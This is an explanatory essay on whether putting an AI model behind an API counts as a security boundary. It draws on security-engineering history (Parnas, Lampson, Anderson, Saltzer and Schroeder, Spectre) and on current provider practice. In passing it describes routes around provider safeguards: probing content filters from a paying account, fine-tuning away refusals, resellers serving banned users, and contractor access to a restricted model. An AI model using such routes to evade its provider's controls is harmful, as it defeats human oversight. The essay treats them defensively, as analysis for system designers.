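# Whether putting an AI model behind an API is a security boundary

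## What stands behind a model API and what a security boundary promises

An application programming interface, or API, is the set of requests that a program accepts from outside and the answers it returns. Developers of most leading AI models offer them only through an API. A customer's program sends text over the internet to the developer's servers, where the model generates a reply that is sent back. The model itself stays on those servers. It is a very large file of weights, the numbers set by training, and anyone with a copy of that file and enough hardware can run the model without its developer.

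Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, named this arrangement and explained the reasons for it. A model is both information, stored in a file that people can inspect and copy, and a tool. An API lets customers use the tool in limited ways while the developer keeps the file. The developer can then set quotas, monitor what customers do, shut out those who break the rules and withdraw a capability that proves dangerous. A developer who has published the file can do hardly any of this. Shevlane's early example is GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI put behind an API in 2020, partly for commercial reasons and partly because it worried about mass-produced disinformation.

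Those claims are about control. Whether the API is also a security boundary, in security engineers' sense of the term, depends on what is behind it and what anyone has promised about it.

### One request from end to end

When a small company builds a travel assistant on a rented model, one of its programmers opens an account with a provider and creates an API key, a secret string that the company's software attaches to every request. Anyone who presents the key gets access, and the provider bills the account's owner. Anthropic's *Authentication*, a guide to API keys for its Claude models, therefore recommends keeping keys in a secrets manager, replacing them periodically and restricting the internet addresses from which they work. The programmer can also set a key to expire, after as little as three hours. According to OpenAI's *API Overview*, a revoked key takes a few seconds to stop working.

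The request arrives at a gateway, the server that faces the internet, where the provider's software matches the key to an account and applies the simplest rules. Anthropic's *HTTP errors* lists a code for each kind of failure: 401 for a bad key, 403 for a key without permission for the thing requested, 413 for a request that is too large, and 429 for an account that has hit its rate limit. Rate limits cap the number of requests and tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per minute, and a separate limit caps monthly spending. Anthropic's *API overview* gives the purpose of these limits as "to prevent misuse and manage capacity", so they serve both security and commercial purposes.

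The text then passes through an input filter, one or more separate programs that classify it before it reaches the model. Microsoft's Foundry service, which provides access to models from OpenAI and others, checks prompts and replies for harmful content in real time and filters them by configured thresholds.

The text then goes to the machines that hold the weights, usually along with other text. The travel company has put a system prompt in front of it, containing instructions that the traveller does not see, and the service may add documents from the company's files. The model produces its reply token by token and retains nothing afterwards; Microsoft describes the models in Foundry as stateless. Conversation histories and uploaded files are kept in ordinary data stores beside the model. One customer's text could reach another through a fault in these surrounding systems, or through later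 training (which Microsoft rules out unless the customer permits it), but processing a request does not change the weights. In an early 2025 edition of the same documentation, Microsoft listed encryption in transit and exclusive access to allocated graphics-processor memory as means of separating customers. In the 2026 edition, Microsoft still promises that other customers cannot access the data but omits that list.

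An output filter reads the reply as the model generates it. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes a classifier that can stop the stream and return the reason for stopping with a policy category, such as "cyber". The software may also reject the input with an error before any reply begins, or the model itself may decline in ordinary prose. These three kinds of refusal look similar to the caller, but the classifier and the input check are programs outside the model, whereas the model's own refusal is output from the same weights that would otherwise have produced the answer.

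A provider may keep a record of a request after returning the reply. Microsoft's abuse monitoring checks for recurring signs of misuse and, when it finds them, may select a sample of the customer's prompts and replies for review, first by AI models and then by employees where necessary. Those employees can open only material that the system has flagged or that is part of a suspicious pattern. They retrieve it by request number from secured workstations after a manager approves access. Some customers get an exemption from storage and human review, though automated review may continue.

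When the request is complete, the travel company has the text of the reply, the reason it ended, an identifier for the request and a count of its remaining quota. OpenAI also reports the processing time in milliseconds. The company does not receive the weights, the raw scores from which the model chose its words, the workings of the filters, the abuse log or anybody else's traffic. Providers often also withhold or summarise the reasoning trace, which is the text some models write before they answer. The traveller uses the model through the company, and does not see the key or the system prompt either.

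### What there is to protect

Security engineers call the things worth protecting assets. A model API has at least seven, and they differ a good deal.

- The weights, which would let a thief run and alter the model without the provider.
- The behaviour that the weights produce, meaning the model's skills and manner of answering, which a rival might reproduce without ever holding the file.
- Hidden text: system prompts and reasoning traces.
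- The training data, which may include private or copyrighted material.
- Other customers' data, from prompts and uploaded files to models that a customer has adapted with its own examples.
- The provider's limits on use, such as a ban on help with computer intrusion.
- Outside systems that the model can reach, for instance a mailbox, a company database or a website that it operates on someone's behalf.

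An attacker can steal the model's weights or a customer's files, or bypass limits on how the model is used. If the model is connected to outside systems, the harm may be an action it takes there, such as deleting a record or sending a message, even if no secret information leaks.

### What makes a separation a security boundary

The most useful definition of a security boundary comes from *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, the rules by which Microsoft decides which Windows flaws to repair. It defines a security boundary as a "logical separation" between the code and data of domains that the system trusts to different degrees. The criteria name ten boundaries and give each a goal. The goal of the user boundary is that one user cannot read or tamper with another's code and data without authorization. The virtual machine boundary has the same goal for guest machines that share a host,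 which is the case closest to a cloud provider with many tenants. All ten are marked "yes" for intent to service, meaning that Microsoft intends to repair violations. Components that Microsoft has not named do not count as boundaries.

When someone reports a flaw, Microsoft asks whether it violates the goal or intent of a boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough to matter. If both answers are yes, Microsoft issues a security update or guidance where that is commercially reasonable. In the first public draft, Microsoft asked about a "promise" it had committed to defending, according to The Register's *Microsoft reveals which Windows bugs it might decide not to fix* (2018).

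Microsoft repairs some features that are not boundaries, such as disk encryption, on the same terms because it expects them to withstand a specific threat. It does not make that commitment for the protections it calls defence in depth, which it lists in a longer table. One of these, address space layout randomization, works only by hiding where the parts of a program are in memory. Windows loads them at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker who has found a flaw does not know which addresses to target. This makes attacks harder, sometimes much harder, but Microsoft does not by default issue a security update when a researcher reports a way to discover the layout. Microsoft reasons that the discovery does no direct harm, since the attacker still needs to start with a flaw in a real boundary or some other trick.

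User Account Control, the Windows prompt that asks for consent before a program gains administrator rights, shows why it matters whether a protection is called a security boundary. In its usual form, the privileged and unprivileged programs ran under the same account and shared its files, so the unprivileged program could tamper with what the privileged one would later load. Microsoft's *PsExec, User Account Control and Security Boundaries*, written when Windows Vista was new, defined a boundary as "a wall through which code and data can't pass" unless a security policy authorizes it. The prompt did not meet that definition, and possible attacks on it, "regardless of ease or scope, are not security bugs". Google Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, described the result in January 2026: a public tool lists 81 techniques for bypassing the prompt, some techniques still work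 on current Windows 11, and malware regularly uses known ones.

Microsoft's replacement, Administrator protection, runs privileged work under a separate hidden account. Microsoft presents it as "a new security boundary with our support to fix any reported security bugs". A Project Zero researcher found nine ways through it before release, and Microsoft fixed all nine. One of them grew out of a quirk that he had noticed years earlier and kept to himself. He had found no practical way to exploit it against the old prompt, and since the prompt was not a boundary he saw no point in reporting it. (The feature has had a bumpy start for other reasons: Microsoft switched it off in late 2025 over a compatibility problem, and as of April 2026 Microsoft still gave no firm date for its return.)

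A security boundary therefore needs a policy, a stated attacker, and someone who undertakes to repair failures, as well as a technical barrier. Without a policy that sets out who may do what, "unauthorized" has no meaning. The attacker must be stated because the same barrier can be a boundary against one attacker and not another. Microsoft treats the separation between ordinary programs and the kernel, the core of Windows, as a boundary against a process without administrator rights, but expressly not against an administrator, who can turn off the protections anyway. The promise to repair failures doesn't make the barrier stronger, as the nine bypasses show, but it does make each bypass a defect that somebody is responsible for and will fix. Without that promise, a bypass of a measure that only makes attack harder may stay open for years.

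### Attackers, and what they would have to achieve

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they can already do and what they want. For a model API, it makes more sense to assume an attacker with an account than an intruder without one. MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, starts with an adversary who has legitimate access. This adversary opens an account like anyone else, queries the model to identify its family, and tests an attack before launching it. Because many applications run on the same few models, a weakness found through the attacker's own account may also be exploitable in a stranger's application. The API key doesn't stop this attacker, but it lets the provider identify which account to bill and which to cut off if it looks suspicious.

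Other attackers start with different access. A thief may have found the travel company's API key in a careless upload. A traveller has no key but can type text that reaches the model. Someone who writes a web page that the assistant reads can also get text to the model, without an account and perhaps without knowing that the assistant exists. An employee of the provider, or an intruder already inside its network, doesn't need to go through the API.

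What counts as success also varies. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, sorted violations into unauthorized release of information (a failure of secrecy), unauthorized modification (a failure of integrity) and unauthorized denial of use. Microsoft likewise classes reading past a boundary separately from gaining more privilege than authorized when it grades the severity of flaws. Providers worry mostly about the secrecy of the weights, hidden text and training data, but customers' files and outside systems need integrity too.

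Control of use is a further aim, and for a model it can be entirely separate from secrecy, since a provider may want customers to use the model but not for certain purposes. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose makers worried about offensive output. They published the model but held back the last piece of code needed to produce text from it. This could not separate acceptable uses from the others, because anyone who found substitute code online could use the chatbot for anything, and nobody else could use it at all. Shevlane's alternative is to control use directly, by vetting customers or blocking certain requests, and to back this with controls on modification and reproduction so that nobody can build a version without the restrictions. The model's behaviour is hard to place under any of these aims, because the provider sells it to every caller in small pieces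 and objects only when someone gathers enough of them to make a copy.

A bank's website is a simpler example of the same distinction. A customer sees a balance and some payments, but not the database behind them. Each request identifies an account, and a customer can alter it to ask for someone else's. The server prevents this snooping by establishing who has logged in, checking whether that person may see the account, and refusing if not. The database's own permissions also limit what the web server may read. Hiding the database is useful, but it doesn't keep other customers out. The accounts would stay closed if the bank published the database's layout but kept the login check, whereas removing the check would let anyone who guessed an account number see that account, even with the database hidden.

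The check also has to run where the customer can't change it. A check inside the web page would be worthless, because the page runs on the customer's own machine. Anthropic similarly tells companies that use its API to keep their keys out of web pages, because anyone who uses a page can read the key in its code. The key belongs on the company's own server, which calls the model on the user's behalf.

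To decide whether a model API is a security boundary, we have to specify which assets it protects, against whom, and by which mechanism. One testable claim is that the weights are safe from a customer with a valid key because no request returns the file. Another is that the ban on help with intrusion holds against that same customer because a classifier reads every reply. Either claim could be true or false regardless of the other.

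## What information hiding in software design protects

Programmers used interfaces long before anyone sold access to a language model, mostly for reasons other than keeping people out. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, set out the
principle behind the practice, information hiding. Each module of a program should conceal a design decision that is likely to change, so that no other module comes to depend on it. A model API also conceals what is behind it, but it has to do so against customers who may try to get at it, which is not the problem Parnas was addressing.

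### The index program

Parnas's example is a program that makes a keyword-in-context index, which lets a reader find a title by any word in it. The program takes a list of lines and forms every circular shift of each one by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. "Wealth of Nations" also yields "of Nations Wealth" and "Nations Wealth of". The program then prints all the shifts of all the lines in alphabetical order. Parnas estimated a good programmer could write it in a week or two, but he asked his readers to treat it as a large project with several people working on it.

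He divided the work in two ways. In one, which we can call the flowchart design, each processing step is a module. An input module reads the lines into memory, packs the characters four to a machine word and records where each line starts. A shifting module builds a table that gives, for every shift, the number of the original line and the address of the shift's first character. An alphabetizing module sorts that table, an output module prints from it, and a master control module runs the others in sequence. Because the modules work directly on shared tables, their programmers all need to know how the tables are laid out.

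In the hiding design, a line storage module keeps the text, and other modules access it only by calling functions. CHAR(r,w,c) returns character c of word w in line r, and the call does not depend on how the characters are packed. The circular shifter has a similar function that behaves as though all the shifts were stored in full, whether or not they are. In the alphabetizer, ITH(i) returns the index of the shift that comes ith in alphabetical order.

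Parnas then listed five decisions that somebody might want to revise later, and worked out which modules each revision would affect.

| Decision to change | Flowchart design | Hiding design |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all the lines in main memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters to a machine word | Every module | Line storage |
| Indexing the shifts instead of storing them in full | Shifting, alphabetizing, output | Circular shifter |
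| Sorting the whole list at once instead of as needed | Alphabetizing, output | Alphabetizer |

Information hiding in software design keeps details from colleagues. In a later memoir, *The Secret History of Information Hiding*, Parnas (2002) traced the idea to a lunch at the Dutch company Philips, where a compiler writer called Jan asked a database expert called Johan what opening a file involved. Johan drew the file's control block on a napkin, with the position of every address and control bit, and Jan's team copied the drawing into their binders. Months later the control block changed, and nobody updated the drawing. The compiler and the database then failed to work together, and the teams took some time to find out why. Jan had no bad intentions and did need some information from Johan, but he got more detail than he needed, and his compiler came to depend on it.

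Parnas tried information hiding on a class of students. He split a project into five modules and had four students write each module by different methods, which gave 1,024 (4⁵) possible programs. He picked 25 combinations at random and eventually got them all to run. No student could tell which version of a neighbouring module theirs would have to work with, so the details of any one version were useless to them.

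Parnas also judged leaks by whether they made a design harder to change. The circular shifter in his 1972 design specified the order of the shifts as well as their contents. Nobody could have abused the order, but Parnas called specifying it a design error because it ruled out an improved version that produced the shifts already sorted.

The running program matters more for security. Parnas pointed out that the two designs might be identical after assembly, the step that turns source code into machine instructions. Calls between modules take time, so he recommended tools that would insert one module's routines directly into another's code, and he accepted that the separation might not be clear in the result. This does no harm to a team that wants to edit source code independently, but an attacker deals with the running program, where a faulty or hostile output module could read the stored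 lines as easily as the line storage module could.

Information hiding had a prominent critic even as a way of organizing colleagues. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that programmers should be able to see each other's work. He thought hiding it was reckless because that relies on every interface being complete and exact, and people find the mistakes in an interface by looking at the work behind it. He withdrew the objection in the anniversary edition twenty years later, writing, "Parnas was right, and I was wrong about information hiding." McConnell (1996) quotes this line in *Missing in Action*, where he complains that design textbooks had nearly forgotten the idea.

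In McConnell's example of information hiding, a program numbers each new object by adding one to the highest number so far. A programmer can write that addition in dozens of places or hide it in a single function, NewID(). A caller who asks for two numbers and gets 1041 and 1042 can guess the rule and the next number. Information hiding has still worked, because a programmer can change the rule inside NewID() without anyone having to edit code elsewhere. But if knowing a number were enough to open a customer's file, the same guess would be a security breach.

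### What "private" means in working languages

Most modern languages let a programmer mark part of an object as private, which sounds like a security measure. Languages differ in how much this restrains other code in the same program.

Python programmers start a name with an underscore to ask other programmers to leave it alone. If the name starts with two underscores, Python rewrites it, so that `__balance` in a class called `Account` becomes `_Account__balance`. This prevents an accidental clash with a variable of the same name in a related class, but anyone who wants the value can still get it by typing the longer name.

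A C++ compiler rejects code that refers to another class's private field by name. But it accepts code that treats an object's address as the address of a run of bytes and reads the field from its position in memory. Nothing in the running program marks those bytes as private.

Java is stricter because it has no such pointers, and both the compiler and the virtual machine that runs Java programs enforce access rules. But a running program can use reflection to look up a field by name, switch off the access check and read the value. Since Java 9, programmers have been able to package code as a named module that blocks outside code from doing this. Code on the traditional class path has no such protection, and whoever starts the program can open a module to reflection with a command-line option.

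All of these stop a well-meaning programmer from depending on a detail by accident, which is what Parnas wanted. Only Java's module rules come close to stopping a determined attacker, and only if the attacker doesn't control how the program starts and can't run machine code inside it.

### The case for encapsulation as protection

Some of Parnas's contemporaries went further and treated encapsulation as a form of protection. Encapsulation bundles data with the operations on it, so that other code uses the operations instead of accessing the data directly. Zilles's *Procedural encapsulation* (1973) had the subtitle "A linguistic protection technique", and Morris's *Protection in Programming Languages* (1973) worked out in detail how a language could enforce encapsulation. Morris started from the problem of bugs, and argued that a program nobody has debugged might as well be the work of a malicious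 enemy, even if the same person wrote all the other programs. On that view, a programmer has to design against the worst that other code could do.

His example is a set of functions that handle intervals, each represented by a pair of numbers with the smaller one first. Other code could misuse an interval in three ways. It could change the pair without using the functions (alteration), look inside the pair (discovery), or pass a function a pair that was never an interval (impersonation). The functions could check everything they receive, but checking can defeat their purpose. If a module keeps sets as sorted lists so that it can search them quickly, confirming that a list is sorted means reading all of it, and by then a simple search from start to end would have found the item.

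Morris proposed seals, for which a language would provide a function that returns a fresh pair of operations, Seal and Unseal. Sealing an object produces a new object on which every operation fails except the matching Unseal. The interval module returns only sealed intervals and keeps both operations private, so outside code cannot examine the contents. Unseal opens only objects that the matching Seal produced, so if the module seals only well-formed pairs, it can rely on their order without checking.

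Morris called the first guarantee authentication and the second limited access. He showed that a program can have authentication alone, so integrity need not depend on secrecy. In a variant he named a trademark, an object stays open to inspection but carries a mark that only the module can apply, much as a safety laboratory marks an appliance it has approved without hiding the wiring.

A company that sells answers from a secret model mainly needs to prevent discovery. His priorities were nearly the reverse. He wrote that discovery presents "no direct threat" to the programmer of the functions, because looking at an interval doesn't break anything, and he expressly left the protection of proprietary programs aside.

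The proprietary case appears three years later in *Operating System Structures to Support Security and Reliable Software* (1976), Theodore Linden's survey for the National Bureau of Standards, the US government's standards agency. In one of his examples, a user runs a text editor with a built-in spelling dictionary, which may be proprietary. The user can have the editor check a file against the dictionary, but only the editor's code can read the dictionary, and only while the editor is running. The user can also give the editor one file to work on and withhold the rest. An API customer is in a very similar position, able to benefit from a model's weights without being able to read them.

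Linden treated a dictionary or file directory as an abstract data type, an object defined by the operations allowed on it. A program that may add an entry to a directory must not be able to write to the directory's memory. The system grants that access only to the code that performs the addition, and removes it when the code finishes. Linden insisted that this protection should not depend on the modules working properly, because they interact in unplanned ways when one of them fails. He also saw malice and error as the same problem in practice. A Trojan horse, a useful program with a hidden harmful purpose, differs from a faulty program only in its author's intent, and the remedy for both is to run each piece of code with the least access it needs.

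Linden thought compilers could enforce some of this, but not all. They can't easily control data that independent programs share while running, or detect a hardware failure, and if security relies on a compiler, somebody has to verify the compiler too. Languages then also varied. Simula 67, a forerunner of today's object-oriented languages, originally let other parts of a program reach a module's data directly, whereas the compiler for CLU, a research language of the 1970s, prevented this. Some designers built the checks into the computer instead. *The Cambridge CAP Computer and its protection system* (Needham and Walker, 1977) described a machine meant to give each program module access to exactly the data it required.

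*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) develops the fullest version of the argument, the object-capability model, for programs that have to work with "potentially malicious components". In an object-capability language, a program can use an object only by holding a reference to it, a value that gives access to the object and that no program can make up. Code can acquire a reference in just four ways: it had the reference from the start, it created the object, it received the reference from its own creator, or it received the reference from another object that already held references to both the code and the object. If none of these has happened, the code cannot use the object, however much an attacker knows about it.

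This turns good modular design into a security policy. A programmer who gives a spelling checker a reference to only one document also prevents it from deleting the others. To keep the option of withdrawing access, the programmer can instead give it a reference to a go-between that forwards requests until someone switches it off. A provider does roughly the same thing when it revokes an API key. "Security as Extreme Modularity", the title of one of Miller's tables, is a fair description of programs written in such a language.

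The model depends on three conditions. First, the language must be memory-safe, so that no program can read or write outside the objects it holds. C++ does not meet this condition, because a miscalculated address can point anywhere in memory. Second, references must be unforgeable. Third, there must be no ambient authority, which is power a program has because of who runs it or where it runs. If the spelling checker can open any file by name, withholding references to files does not protect them. If all three conditions hold, and the language and hardware work as specified, encapsulation can be a security boundary inside a single program.

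### Spectre and site isolation

Web browsers relied on that proviso for years. A web page contains code, often from several websites, which the browser runs on the user's machine. Wallach, Balfanz and colleagues observed in a 1997 paper on Java security that browsers had to rely on software for basic memory safety, both for speed and to work on different kinds of computer. An operating system instead gives each process, or running program, its own address space, the range of memory it can refer to. Two websites in one browser process shared an address space, and the rules of the scripting language kept them apart.

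Researchers disclosed the Spectre attacks in January 2018. A modern processor predicts the result of a check, runs ahead before the check finishes, and discards the work if the prediction was wrong. In one form of the attack, a script asks for an item beyond the end of a list. The language's check will refuse the request, but by then the processor has fetched the forbidden byte and used it to decide which of 256 other memory locations to load. The processor discards the result, but the location it loaded stays in the cache, a small, fast memory. The script then times its own reads of all 256 locations, and the fastest read reveals the byte. Under the language's rules, the script never read anything it shouldn't have. Packet Storm's *Chrome Adds Ambitious Browser Mitigation For Spectre* gave the example of a malicious advertisement that could steal a user's data from the site that displayed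 it.

*Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think*, from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, set out the options. Spectre needs a clock, so the engineers had removed some precise timers and made another coarser. But web pages contain many things that can serve as a clock, and even surprisingly coarse ones work. The engineers could also alter the machine code the browser generates to remove the patterns Spectre exploits, but they thought it very likely impossible to find them all. They concluded that they should assume "any active code can read any data in the same address space" and stop relying on checks inside the process.

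Site isolation follows from that assumption. Chrome puts pages from different sites into different processes, so another site's data is generally not in the attacker's address space. Google (2018) announced that this greatly reduced the threat and that it therefore planned to restore precise timers on desktop computers. In the longer term, it aimed to treat the whole process that displays a page as untrusted, so that the separation would hold even if an attacker took full control of that process.

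Chromium's engineers reported that site isolation used about 10 per cent more memory, and more than that on many Android phones. It counted every subdomain of an address as part of the same site, so a page from a company's forgotten and compromised server could still share a process with its main website. The filter that keeps other sites' data out of a process did not cover images, scripts or several other kinds of file. The threat model excluded attacks that read across processes, because only the hardware and the operating system could restore that separation. Site isolation therefore relies on a stronger mechanism than before, but that mechanism still has to be trusted.

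A model API protects the weights with the kind of separation that browser makers eventually had to adopt. The customer's code runs on the customer's computer and the weights are not in its memory, so it cannot reach them by casting a pointer or looking up a private field. This is a real separation between parties with different levels of trust, and it comes from keeping the weights on another machine whose operators control what leaves it. The same interface could be put in front of a model on a programmer's own laptop, where it would not protect the weights.

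### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system must remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key, which is short and easy to replace, has to stay secret. Security engineers have since applied this rule well beyond ciphers.

Morris's seals satisfy Kerckhoffs's rule. He published a program that implements them, but even a reader who has studied every line can't open a sealed object without a password that no code outside the module can obtain. Address space layout randomization is more fragile because it works only while an attacker doesn't know where a program's parts are in memory. Chromium's engineers listed it among the protections that Spectre can bypass. Kerckhoffs's rule allows designers to hide a design to make attacks harder, as long as they don't rely on its secrecy.

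A provider can reasonably decline to publish how its filters work, since this slows attackers down and each failed attempt may draw attention. But an attacker with an account can keep testing a filter within the account's limits, so if a provider claims that the filter blocks help with computer intrusion, that claim should hold even against someone who knows how the filter works. The rule fits the weights less well. They have to stay secret, as a key does, but they are long and hard to replace. A provider can revoke a stolen API key in seconds, but a stolen copy of the weights keeps working for whoever has it.

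## What access control adds and how much of it a model API has

A customer of a model API can use the weights without reading them. *Protection* (Lampson, 1971) describes a similar arrangement, in which other people can "only call, but not read" a proprietary compiler, and its owner charges by the number of statements it compiles. Lampson wanted such arrangements to hold even when the caller and the owner mistrust each other. This requires access control as well as information hiding. Access control consists of rules on which party may do what to which object, and a mechanism that enforces them.

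### Lampson's access matrix

Lampson began with an idealized computer whose programs share nothing and can only send each other messages. The system itself writes the sender's number at the front of every message, and the sender cannot alter it. The recipient can therefore choose to do something for one program and no other. The number doesn't need to be secret, because knowing it does not help anyone impersonate the program. An API key gives weaker assurance because the caller supplies it, so anyone who copies the key can pose as the customer.

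Lampson devised the access matrix for programs that need to share things. It is a table with a row for each party and a column for each object. Lampson called the parties domains, but most later writers call them subjects. Each cell lists the operations that the subject may perform on the object, such as read, write or call. When a program asks to read a file, the file-management software checks the cell where the program's row meets the file's column, and refuses the request if "read" isn't there.

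Most cells in a real access matrix are empty, so systems store only the filled ones. Storing them by row gives each subject a set of capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets for particular objects. The references in Miller's object-capability languages work this way. Storing them by column gives each object an access control list of the subjects that may use it. A model provider usually keeps permissions on its own servers and uses the API key only to find the customer's account, so it can withdraw a permission without the customer's cooperation.

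Lampson also gave some permissions a copy flag, which lets a subject pass them on to others. A model provider can forbid customers to share their access, but it can't prevent sharing by withholding a flag. The travel company passes travellers' questions to the model under its own key. A reseller could do the same for people whom the provider has banned, and under the provider's matrix their calls would still count as one customer's permitted calls.

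### The reference monitor

A matrix specifies a policy, and something has to enforce it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes what the enforcement mechanism should be like. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then it had mostly given every user the same clearance and guarded the perimeter. Anderson's panel thought the defences against outsiders were largely adequate, but it worried about the "malicious user", who already has legitimate access and tries to get more, much like an attacker with an API account.

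Operating systems of the time offered this user plenty of openings. Nearly all of an operating system ran with unrestricted power over the machine, and at 100,000 instructions or more it was too large for anyone to establish that every part was correct. Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor, which checks each attempt by a program to use an object against the permissions of the user it is running for. It also checks the kind of use, so permission to read a file does not allow a program to write to it. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

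- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs on every access, including those by the operating system itself.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test it until they are sure that it is correct.

The panel also considered letting users run only fixed transactions and not write their own programs, a defence that resembles an API. Anderson concluded that this reduces the threat but does not remove it. A user may still find a flaw by sending commands out of order, supplying nonsense values or interrupting the system at awkward moments, or may know of a trapdoor that an accomplice has built into the software.

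Saltzer and Schroeder turned this kind of experience into design principles three years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their principle of complete mediation, which is to check every access to every object, states Anderson's second requirement as a general rule. They applied it to start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running. They also distrusted systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. A revoked OpenAI key that still works for a few seconds is a small example of this problem.

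Three of their other principles matter here. Least privilege, which Linden also urged, gives each program and user only the access needed for the job. Open design is Kerckhoffs's rule applied to computers, and it also lets a sceptical customer inspect the mechanism. Fail-safe defaults refuse access unless a rule permits it. A mistake then tends to lock somebody out, and that person complains. If a system allows access unless a rule forbids it, a mistake lets somebody in and may go unnoticed.

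Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings, since a design that violates one may still be sound. Practitioners have adopted them unevenly. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege had become standard in security work while complete mediation had "failed to thrive".

### A matrix for a model API

The table below shows one sensible policy for a model provider. An endpoint is an address at which the API accepts one kind of request. The generation endpoint returns text, and the fine-tuning endpoint further trains a customer's own version of the model on examples the customer supplies.

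| | Weights file | Generation endpoint | Fine-tuning endpoint | Another customer's logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous caller | None | None | None | None |
| Customer | None | Call, within a quota | Call, with own data | None |
| Vetted researcher | None | Call, with some filters off | Call, with own data | None |
| Provider's engineer | Load onto servers, but not copy elsewhere | Call, for testing | Call, for testing | Read flagged items, after approval |

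Ordinary software can enforce nearly everything in the first three rows exactly. The gateway's checks on keys and quotas require no judgement, and permission to fine-tune is a yes-or-no setting stored with the account. *Baseline Security Controls*, from the American research organization RAND, recommends giving every application its own token with minimum privileges. The travel company's key, for instance, should be able to generate text but not start a fine-tuning job.

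The logs need the same ownership check as the accounts on the bank's website, and complete mediation requires that check at every endpoint that can return them. The check is easy to program, but a provider may have dozens of endpoints and can easily forget it on one. If a rarely used endpoint for exporting old conversations omits it, any customer who finds that endpoint can read other people's records.

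The vetted researcher's row depends on how the provider decides who belongs in it, which the matrix doesn't cover. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, an unauthorized group reportedly reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model in April 2026, on the day the company launched the limited release, through access it had given to a contractor. Reaching a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but finer endpoint permissions would not help if the gateway authenticated these users as the contractor.

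The engineer's permission to load the weights without copying them elsewhere is the hardest entry to enforce. A program has to read a file to load it, and any program that can read a file can usually copy it. Ordinary file permissions have no setting that allows reading but prevents copying. The provider therefore has to take read access away from the engineer and give it to a small deployment program that can only move weights between approved servers. The engineer can then send requests to that program but cannot open the file, so the program is also an API, used by the provider's own staff.

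### A rule with no object

A provider might add the rule "do not help with a weapon". The other rules each name a subject, an operation and an object, but this one applies to every customer and forbids no endpoint. A request for help with a weapon uses the same call as a request for a recipe, and a toxicologist and a poisoner might even send the same question. The matrix has one cell for a customer calling the generation endpoint, and both requests belong in it.

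The provider could write "call for harmless purposes" in the cell of the access matrix. Lampson's system would allow that, because it leaves the meaning of almost all entries to the program in charge of the object. That program would then have to judge people's purposes from their text. The provider could instead split the endpoint in two, one for sensitive chemistry and one for everything else, but some program would have to make the same judgement to sort the requests.

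Some access rules depend on what the data contain. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a salary file whose owner might permit access to all salaries under $15,000. A system can enforce such a rule with a protected subsystem, a set of programs that alone can touch the data and that outsiders can enter only at specified points. A model API closely fits that description. But a program can apply the salary rule exactly by comparing two numbers, while no such comparison can determine whether a paragraph helps with a weapon. Providers therefore use classifiers to estimate this, and the classifiers sometimes flag harmless text and sometimes miss harmful text.

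These classifiers also reverse the fail-safe default. The generation endpoint returns an answer unless a filter blocks it, so when a filter misses something, the caller gets the answer and nobody complains. A provider can make part of the policy exact by checking who the caller is instead of what the request contains, for example by letting only vetted laboratories call a model with the chemistry filter switched off. This reduces the number of people the provider has to trust, but the provider still has to judge the content of everyone else's requests.

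### The API against Anderson's requirements

If the network is set up properly, a customer's request can reach the model only through the gateway, which checks every request. This meets the requirement of complete mediation for the endpoints but not for the weights, because programs and staff inside the company access the weights without going through the gateway. The inference server, the program that loads the weights into memory and runs the model, reads them constantly. Backup software may copy them, and engineers move them when they add machines.

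Customers cannot tamper with the key check or the quota counter by sending requests, unless the software has a flaw. Employees can change both, so the provider needs rules on who may do so and who reviews the changes. The model's refusals are easier to tamper with, because a customer who fine-tunes the model changes the weights that produce them. If a provider relies on those refusals to enforce its policy, its fine-tuning endpoint lets customers change part of the enforcement mechanism.

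The gateway can also be small enough to check completely. Looking up a key, comparing two account numbers and counting requests take little code, so a reviewer can read it all and test every branch. A content classifier contains a great many learned parameters. Its developers can measure its error rate on sample texts, but they can't prove that it will correctly classify every text an attacker might write. The inference server is also too large to check completely, and its size matters more because the same program handles the attacker's text and the model's weights.

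A well-built gateway is close to a reference monitor for calls to endpoints. Other software has to handle the content of permitted calls, and a separate mechanism has to protect the weights file.

### What protects the weights file

A careful installation separates customers from the weights in several ways. The gateway runs on different machines from the model, and they have no copy of the weights and no permission to fetch one. The inference servers accept connections only from the gateway and cannot open connections to the internet. The storage system keeps the weights encrypted and releases them only to the inference servers. Few employees can change any of these settings. RAND recommends firewalls, network segmentation and encryption of this kind for any deployed model.

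Nothing on this list comes from the design of the API. Another provider could offer the same endpoints and leave a forgotten copy of the weights on an open file server, and its customers couldn't tell from using the API.

The large size of model weights helps protect them from theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) estimated that the weights of leading models take up terabytes, and proposed that providers of the most sensitive models use hardware to limit how fast data can leave. A one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days to copy through a link capped at one megabyte a second, but the same link could carry over 100,000 words of ordinary text every second. Some experts RAND consulted thought such a limit would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate use, while others thought it would be ineffective and very harmful to the service. The limit gives less protection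 to a busy service, which needs more outgoing capacity and so would let a thief copy the weights faster.

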